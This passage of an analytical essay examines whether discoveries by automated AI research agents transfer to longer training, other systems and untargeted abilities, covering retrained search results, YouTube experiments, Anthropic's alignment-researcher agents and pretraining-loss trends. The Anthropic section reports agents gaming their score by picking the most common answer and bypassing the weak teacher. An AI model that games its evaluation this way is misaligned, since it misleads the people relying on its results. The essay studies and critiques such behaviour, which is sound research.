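| Training time to reach the threshold | 600 s | 210 s |
| Computation per training token | 239 million operations | 52 million operations |
| Peak training memory | 44.0 GiB | 0.37 GiB |
| Memory kept for each user's text | 33,790 KiB | 1 KiB |
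| Time to generate 512 tokens | 465 ms | 50 ms |
| Time to read a 1,536-token prompt and generate 512 more | 642 ms | 29 ms |

Each result comes from a different program, and some of these programs would be poor general-purpose models. One kilobyte of memory can hold very little about a text of 2,048 tokens. A model with so little memory can still pass the quality threshold, because most words are predictable from the few before them, but it would probably do badly at tasks that require finding something much earlier in the text. This weakness would barely raise the average prediction error, which is what the threshold measures.

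### Six programs retrained for an hour

To see whether such programs keep their advantage, Chen and colleagues took two from each of three searches, which minimised training time, tokens and updates respectively. They retrained all six, unchanged, from scratch for 60 minutes, alongside the starting program. The savings in the table compare the resources each program had used after 30 minutes with those the starting program needed to reach the same quality.

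| Objective | Search method | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | | | 0.9295 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Optimizer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
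| Optimizer updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |

After half an hour, all six programs were well ahead of the starting program. The GEAR program, whose reversal the first section described, had used 1.004 billion tokens to reach a quality that took the starting program 1.771 billion. By the end of the hour, all six had fallen behind the starting program by 0.8% to 5.1%. The four programs from the time and token searches lost their lead between minutes 42 and 51.

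The two programs selected for using few updates came closest to the starting program. This could easily be chance, since there was only one run per program and two programs per objective.

### Learning rates that finish early

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals to programs that lower the learning rate too soon. A simplified model of one weight shows why this helps at first and hurts later. Suppose the loss is $h\phi^2/2$, where $\phi$ is the weight's distance from its best value and $h$ is the steepness. Each measured gradient also contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, because it comes from only one batch of data. Starting from distance $\phi_0$ and taking small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the expected loss after $t$ steps is approximately

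$$\frac{h\phi_0^2}{2}\,e^{-2\eta h t} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\left(1-e^{-2\eta h t}\right)$$

The first term is the remaining distance to the best value, which shrinks faster with a high learning rate. The second is the jitter that noisy steps cause around that value, and it is proportional to the learning rate. A run therefore usually starts with large steps to cover the distance and ends with small ones to remove the jitter. Lowering the rate produces a quick improvement, but after that the first term hardly shrinks.

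The GEAR program spent its last 33 minutes at 2% of the full learning rate. In this model, those minutes cover only as much distance as 40 seconds at the full rate. The AutoScientists program that had minimised training time had a learning rate of zero from about minute 24, so it scored the same 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes.

The starting program improved late instead, from 0.9593 to 0.9295 in roughly the last 12 minutes. Such a large drop suggests that it was lowering its learning rate then. If so, the comparison at 30 minutes was between programs that had finished their learning-rate schedules and one that was still partway through its own. A starting program scheduled to finish at 30 minutes would probably have done better, and the savings of up to 43.3% would have been smaller.

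The same problem puts the discovered programs at a disadvantage at 60 minutes. Nobody stretched their schedules to fit the longer run, so their final scores mix the schedule's effect with the effects of every other change. Six more one-hour runs with stretched schedules would show how much of each program's advantage was real.

The timing also suggests that training length was only part of the cause. The best AutoScientists result for training time with Opus 5 was 240 seconds, which is 40% of the ten-minute limit, just as minute 24 is 40% of an hour. If this was the retrained program, it probably set its schedule as a fraction of the time available and timed it to finish just as the model reached the quality threshold. Nothing after that point affected its score in the search. Such a program would waste the last 60% of a run of any length, including the ten-minute runs it was designed for.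 In that case, it failed the one-hour test largely because the objective had changed from reaching a threshold quickly to getting the best final quality.

Commenters on *autoresearch* had worried about a related problem, that five-minute runs might favour changes that help a model learn quickly but stop improving at a worse level. One suggested in the Hacker News thread that a search could fit a curve to each run, extrapolate it, and give promising candidates more time. This would help with architecture changes but would be less reliable for learning-rate schedules, because lowering the rate bends the curve in ways that its earlier part doesn't predict.

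Longer scoring runs are the more direct fix, but they leave time for fewer candidates. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing 20 GPU-hours, ranging from 60 runs of 20 minutes to 12 runs of 100 minutes. The goal was to find the smallest model that scored below 2.0 bits per byte, a very easy threshold. The 20-minute runs found the smallest model, with 123,000 parameters, but it scored 1.986, barely under the threshold. The 100-minute runs ended with a model of 7.9 million parameters that scored a much better 1.152. The search didn't reward quality beyond the threshold, so these results don't show which division would be best for a more realistic goal.

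### Do ideas transfer better than finished programs?

Chen and colleagues also collected the discoveries from all their searches into a library of ideas. They gave it to an agent with a new objective, the best final quality after up to an hour of training. The agent could combine, modify or ignore the ideas. With the same number of parameters as the starting program, its best design reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295. The improvement came in several steps:

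| Design | Bits per byte after up to an hour |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.9295 |
| One value-embedding table shared between layers, feed-forward width reallocated | 0.9192 |
| Feed-forward width spread unevenly across the layers | 0.9139 |
| Value embeddings used only at selected layers | 0.9122 |
| Two independent half-width feed-forward blocks in each layer | 0.9112 |

The first step provided more than half the gain. The last step, splitting the feed-forward block into two independent blocks, gave the best result. Applying the same block twice, which adds computation but no new weights, gave 0.9349, worse than the starting program.

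Selection bias can't explain the whole improvement, because 203 of the 305 valid candidates beat the starting program. But it does make the ranking at the top meaningless, since the two best designs differ by 0.000008 bits per byte and each had only one run.

The final scores also give the clearest measure of the gain, about 2.0%. The paper reports larger reductions in training loss, 4.9% with equal data and 2.8% with equal computation. Both figures probably compare the finished design with the starting program partway through its run, when its learning rate was still high.

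The two experiments differ in more than whether they tested ideas or finished programs, so they don't establish that ideas survive longer training and finished programs don't. The retrained programs came from searches that scored ten-minute runs and rewarded speed. The library search scored runs of up to an hour and rewarded final quality, so it selected its designs under the same conditions used to test them. It also used up to about 300 GPU-hours, compared with at most 17 for each original search.

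The first round of the library search is the best evidence of how well the ideas worked before this new selection. None of its 56 valid candidates beat the starting program, compared with 44 of 56 in the second round and all 25 in the last. Some early candidates may have combined good ideas badly, so the ideas may still have been useful on their own. But the results show that the library alone was not enough, and that the agent needed experiments at the longer training length to work out which ideas to use and how.

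A control search with the same agent, one-hour runs and number of experiments, but without the library, could measure what the library added. Chen and colleagues describe no such search. If one also reached about 0.911, the gain would be due to searching at the right run length, not to the earlier discoveries.

Ideas are still likely to be more portable than finished programs. A program includes the schedule, batch size and other settings that suited its original objective, while someone who reuses only the idea can set these again. Of the ten ideas that Chen and colleagues trace in the final design's history, eight concern the architecture and two concern the optimizer or its schedule. Sharing a table between layers doesn't depend on the length of the run the way a learning-rate schedule does.

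Another experiment fits this explanation. The team started a search for shorter training time from a program already optimised to minimise parameters. The resulting program needed 450 seconds to reach the threshold, while searches by Opus 5 from the ordinary starting program got this down to 210 to 270 seconds. The agent and the number of experiments may have differed, but the optimised program doesn't seem to have been a useful starting point for the new objective. It worked better as the start of a search to reduce computation per token, which cut that computation by another 33.7% and kept all of the earlier saving in parameters.

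### Live tests at YouTube

A lower loss may not make a model more useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this at YouTube in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), where agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro modified the model that ranks recommended videos. One agent proposed changes and scored them on recorded data. A second agent chose the most promising changes and ran live experiments that showed some users the new recommendations and others the existing ones. Engineers supplied the initial research ideas and reviewed the final results.

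The table shows the effect of seven changes on the main measures of success, for YouTube as a whole and for the part of the site where the model ran. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Change | Whole of YouTube | That part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop optimizer in place of Adagrad | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Settings that made training 4 times faster | −0.01% | +0.06% |
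| Settings that made it another 2 times faster | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gated layers, similar to those in SwiGLU | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| GELU and normalisation in the gates | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| A new signal in the reward formula | +0.05%* | +0.17%* |
| Retuned settings in the reward formula | +0.05%* | +0.21%* |

These effects are small, but so are most improvements to a product that engineers have refined for years. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the team's manual launches over the previous six months on the site-wide measure, and better than 73% on the local one. Neither of the two faster training setups did measurable harm, which was the only requirement for them.

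The refined gates lowered the offline loss and improved results on their own part of the site, but had no detectable effect on YouTube as a whole, perhaps because they drew viewers away from other parts of the site. Judged only by an offline score or a local test, this change would have looked as good as the original gates.

The largest local gain in the table came from settings that the agents tuned using only live experiments, so no offline proxy could mislead the search. Within two weeks, the agents found settings that improved both measures, after engineers had tried for months without success. But live experiments are slow and bad candidates affect real users, so this approach can cover only a few settings.

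Wang and colleagues describe the changes that succeeded but don't report how many offline winners failed in live tests, so we can't calculate how reliable the offline score was. The confidence intervals also don't account for the selection of the best changes from many, although most of the local gains are large enough that selection alone is unlikely to explain them.

The team then ran the agents on another part of YouTube, with different data and a different model. This time the agents chose the FTRL optimizer instead of RMSprop, and an architecture called Wide & Deep instead of gates. The new architecture improved the local measure by 1.10%, far more than anything in the first deployment. As with AlphaEvolve's applications, this is evidence that the search procedure is general but not that the individual discoveries are, because the team reports no test of the first model's changes on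 the second.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) includes the most direct test of moving an agent's discovery from small models to a company's own training system. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

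$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Two researchers spent a week on existing methods and reached 0.23 with small open models. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after about 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of around $18,000.

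The best method partly generalized to new tasks. It scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset that the agents had not used, but only 0.47 on a coding one, which is twice what the researchers had achieved on the original task. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding, so a high score in the search did not guarantee any benefit on a new task.

When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early trial that changed the model, the data and the training code together, so the result doesn't establish which of these mattered or rule out a small benefit. Anthropic explains the result by saying that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and suggests letting them test ideas on several models and datasets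 during the search.

Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and excluded such results, but only because people inspected what the agents had done.

### ASI-Arch's architectures

The boldest claim for agent-designed architectures has not yet been tested at large scale. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu and colleagues presented ASI-Arch, a group of agents that proposed, programmed and tested new forms of linear attention. The computation linear attention needs grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with its square as in ordinary attention. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, the team reported 106 designs that outperformed its human-designed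 baselines.

The ASI-Arch search used models of about 20 million parameters, and the team retested promising designs at about 340 million, which removed those that worked only in the smallest models. That is still well below the 1.2 billion parameters at which Zhao and colleagues began their comparison of Transformer changes, and one of the two clearest winners in that comparison failed to train at 3 billion. There seems to be no published independent test of ASI-Arch's designs at a billion parameters or more. Training the best few alongside a tuned baseline at that size, with several seeds each, would take much less compute than the original search if the runs were as short as Zhao and colleagues' 23 billion tokens.

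## What would an automated research loop improve besides its own target?

An automated research loop would probably improve many abilities if it found more efficient ways to compute or better ways to train base models, but far fewer if its discoveries only suited one kind of scored task. Measurements from late 2026 show AI progress speeding up, and METR thinks AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The measurements are much weaker evidence of how general the underlying discoveries are, because they describe finished models, which also benefit from larger training runs and years of human research.

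The question comes from the argument that AI research could automate itself, with AI systems speeding up the search for better training methods, and those methods producing stronger models that search even faster. If the methods are general, the loop also improves abilities nobody was targeting, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with dangerous biology. If they are narrow, the loop could become very good at its own benchmark without improving much else.

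A discovery spills over if it improves abilities that the search did not score. This is different from transfer to a new setting. A learning-rate schedule fitted to one company's largest training run might improve everything the resulting model does and still be useless to everyone else. The schedule still has to transfer to that run from the small proxy tasks on which the loop scores its candidates.

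### Who expects broad spillover?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the clearest reason to expect improvements beyond the loop's own target. It argues that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict a very large body of data. Anything that makes the resulting base model better at prediction should then help every skill that developers build on it.

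OpenAI's history fits this view. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexities (another name for the loss) that Pachocki reported on the company's main test set. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So a general improvement could bring a dangerous ability with it, and it would be hard to predict from the loss when that would happen.

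Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is more cautious about using loss as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Loss therefore leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan isn't arguing against spillover, but if a large part of progress comes from reinforcement learning, an argument based on better predictors applies only to the rest of that progress.

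In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a large and growing gap between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They also expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. Both views are compatible with discoveries being general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which are among the most general technologies and still took time to spread.

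These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each concerns a different way for a gain to spread.

### Cheaper computation

A faster kernel helps any model that runs the same operation on a chip where the speedup holds. The benefit doesn't depend on the model's task, so it extends equally to dangerous and harmless abilities.

This route is also weak at present. A faster kernel that computes the same function doesn't make the model more capable. Abilities improve only if someone uses the time saved for more training or more experiments. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg's estimate of what a lower loss is worth implies that using that time to train longer would lower the loss by only about 0.04 to 0.05%. It would take many such savings to make a noticeable difference in what the model can do.

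To predict the spillover, researchers would need to time complete models with and without the new kernel, including models with other architectures, because the benefit depends on how much of the total time the operation takes. They would also need to know how the saved computing time was used, since a company that runs more experiments with it may gain more than one that trains slightly longer.

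### Better training recipes

Pachocki's argument applies most directly to the base model's architecture, optimizer and data. It also makes a prediction that could be tested. Suppose that a new recipe matches the loss of an old-recipe model trained with $m_{\text{target}}$ times the computation. On some other ability $k$, which the search never scored, it matches an old-recipe model trained with $m_k$ times the computation. A natural measure of spillover is

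$$S_k = \frac{\ln m_k}{\ln m_{\text{target}}}$$

A value of 1 means that ability $k$ improved as much as the equivalent amount of extra training would have improved it. Zero means no spillover, and a negative value means the ability got worse. If the loss improved as though computation had doubled, but a biology test score improved as though computation had risen by 20%, $S_k$ would be about 0.26.

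Measuring this requires training base models of several sizes with the old recipe and at least one with the new recipe, then applying identical reinforcement learning to all of them. This is expensive, but a company that fits scaling curves already has most of the old-recipe models. Loss alone can't replace the test, because small differences in loss predicted task scores poorly in the comparisons of Transformer changes.

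Other evidence suggests that loss is still a reasonable starting point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying new abilities as a function of pretraining loss instead of model size or computation, because smaller models can also show abilities once thought exclusive to large ones.

Most of the optimizers tested at Stanford lost part of their advantage in larger models, but some designs gain advantage as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at $10^{20}$ training operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A loop that scores candidates on small models could easily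 miss such a design, because a 10% gain is hard to tell from noise.

Davidson's own concern is whether the loop can sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips. In many models of the process, this depends on

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

Progress accelerates by itself if $r$ is above 1 and peters out if it is below. But companies have estimated efficiency gains while also enlarging their training runs, which inflates the estimate for any method that works better at scale. In another made-up example, a company trains a 2026 model with $3\times10^{25}$ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. If the company instead used the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of $10^{25}$, the old methods might need only $2.5\times10^{25}$ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times.

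Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small. With these numbers, the growth rate falls from $\ln 3.3$ to $\ln 2.5$, or by about 24%, so the correction would reverse the forecast only if the uncorrected $r$ lay between 1 and about 1.3. Nobody outside the companies knows whether $r$ falls in that narrow range, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures.

### Gains fitted to one score

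Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on tasks that a program can check. A research loop that tunes this training stage could raise its target score but leave other abilities unchanged.

Epoch AI reported a result in April 2026 that illustrates what limited spillover could look like. Three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived, but an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 kept rising at a steady rate. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools, a setup that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Since scores still rose, the gains elsewhere may have spilled over a little. This is only one benchmark, and people rather than an automated loop designed the training methods involved.

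Agents recovered almost the whole performance gap in Anthropic's small models, but their method showed no significant benefit in the company's production system. This is a machine-found example, although the failure in this case was one of transfer.

Detecting a gain fitted to the target requires tests that differ from the target and from each other. Developers would have to run them before and after each accepted change, and compare the results with those of a model that got the same amount of ordinary training instead. Most of the tests for dangerous abilities already exist, since companies run them before a release. Running them on each change, not only on the finished model, would show which discoveries had also improved those abilities.

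### The pretraining-loss data of November 2026

OpenAI has published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

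The ratio is high as much because progress was slow in the preceding years as because it was fast in recent months. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss had dropped by 0.08 within about a year, and the pace of 2026 is at most twice as fast as that.

The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same text into fewer tokens and the figures don't correct for this, the loss per token is higher, so progress between those two models, and therefore during the slow years, looks smaller than it was.

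According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a note on December 5 about why the loss of OpenAI's models breaks sharply from its trend while two broad capability indices do not. This gap suggests that not every improvement in prediction spreads quickly to other skills. One of the indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that its frontier rose in a straight line from September 2024, by about 14 points a year. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they make use of several output tokens, which a test of predicting existing text wouldn't capture.

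Capability can also rise without any change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to GPT-4o and o3 in the published data, and *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates the size of the effect for open-weight models.

| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the later o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
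| Open-weight reasoning models over time | Held fixed | Rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%) |
| OpenAI's models since February 2026 | Falls 7.1 times as fast as before | No matching break |

Lorica attributes much of o3's lead to reinforcement learning. If Ivanov's estimate is right, roughly half of recent progress in open models came from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. Pachocki may still be right that a good predictor underlies everything else. But a loop that improved only the loss would directly improve only one part of capability, and the other parts might take time to benefit.

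### How much of the drop did machines find?

A loss curve can't show what an automated research loop would improve besides its own target, because it combines the effects of larger runs, better data and better methods, whoever devised them. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that the drop in loss in 2026 did not yet reflect one.

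The break in the curve also has a plausible explanation that doesn't require machine discoveries. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break falls at about the same time. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power that had been waiting for a larger run. gw presents this as the default explanation unless a better one is found, not as established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

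Human researchers were also rapidly reducing the computation needed for training before agents could do much of the research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. A two-year backlog of improvements at that pace would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 8 to 16.

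OpenAI could separate these causes with a few more training runs. Using GPT-5.2's recipe with as much computation as GPT-6.2 used would show what scale contributed, and using the new recipe at the old scale, as Davidson recommends, would show what the methods contributed. The company would then have to record who or what proposed each change. METR did a small public version of this last step in an April 2026 study, described in its *Notes*, that classified human and agent contributions to the modded-nanogpt contest.

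### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated AI's contribution there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

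METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, AI supplies about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at around 1.2 times that rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the speed-up.

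The 80% covers all the help that researchers get from AI, including code for experiments that people thought up, which makes human discoveries arrive sooner. The share due to improvements that AI found by itself must therefore be smaller than the total, possibly much smaller, and METR's figures don't give it. Faster coding also leads to a smaller speed-up in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from bigger training runs and more spending on data.

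Even the speed-up has a competing explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so METR may have measured the effect of the same training change at Anthropic a year later. METR thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is good evidence of transfer, since a training method invented by people would have had a similar effect at two companies with different models and code.

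METR's assessment is mainly evidence about speed, and only indirectly about generality. An index built from many benchmarks covers much more than a single proxy score, so a rise in it suggests that improvements helped on a range of tasks. But the tasks mostly have clear answers, and developers can tune their models to them. One of METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

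The most relevant evidence may not be public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers." This is weak evidence that some of Anthropic's findings would work elsewhere. A trick that suited only Anthropic's own code would be of little use to a competitor, but the redacted information could also include facts about strategy or computing resources, which could help competitors too.

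### Verifiable and open-ended work

The growing gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended work bears more directly on spillover. The gap wouldn't grow if training on checkable tasks improved every other ability equally, which suggests that some gains stay close to the tasks that produced them. Partial spillover is still possible, because open-ended abilities can improve while falling further behind. The gap doesn't show whether machine-found improvements are narrower than human ones, because both kinds go into the same models.

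Progress on open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question or noticing that a result is suspicious, may lag behind the ability to run experiments. This lag could slow an automated research loop and lead it to produce many improvements fitted to its own target but few general ones.

Limited spillover would be only partly reassuring, because some dangerous abilities are easy to score. An attack on a computer system either succeeds or fails, so a loop could improve such attacks by the same methods it uses for ordinary programming, and gains in programming could carry over to them. Manipulating an organisation over several months is much harder to score, so limited spillover would protect more against dangers of that kind. Testing for spillover would mean measuring both kinds of ability with and without individual machine-found changes, using the same amount of training compute. METR's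 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) addresses a different question, judging that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, though those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
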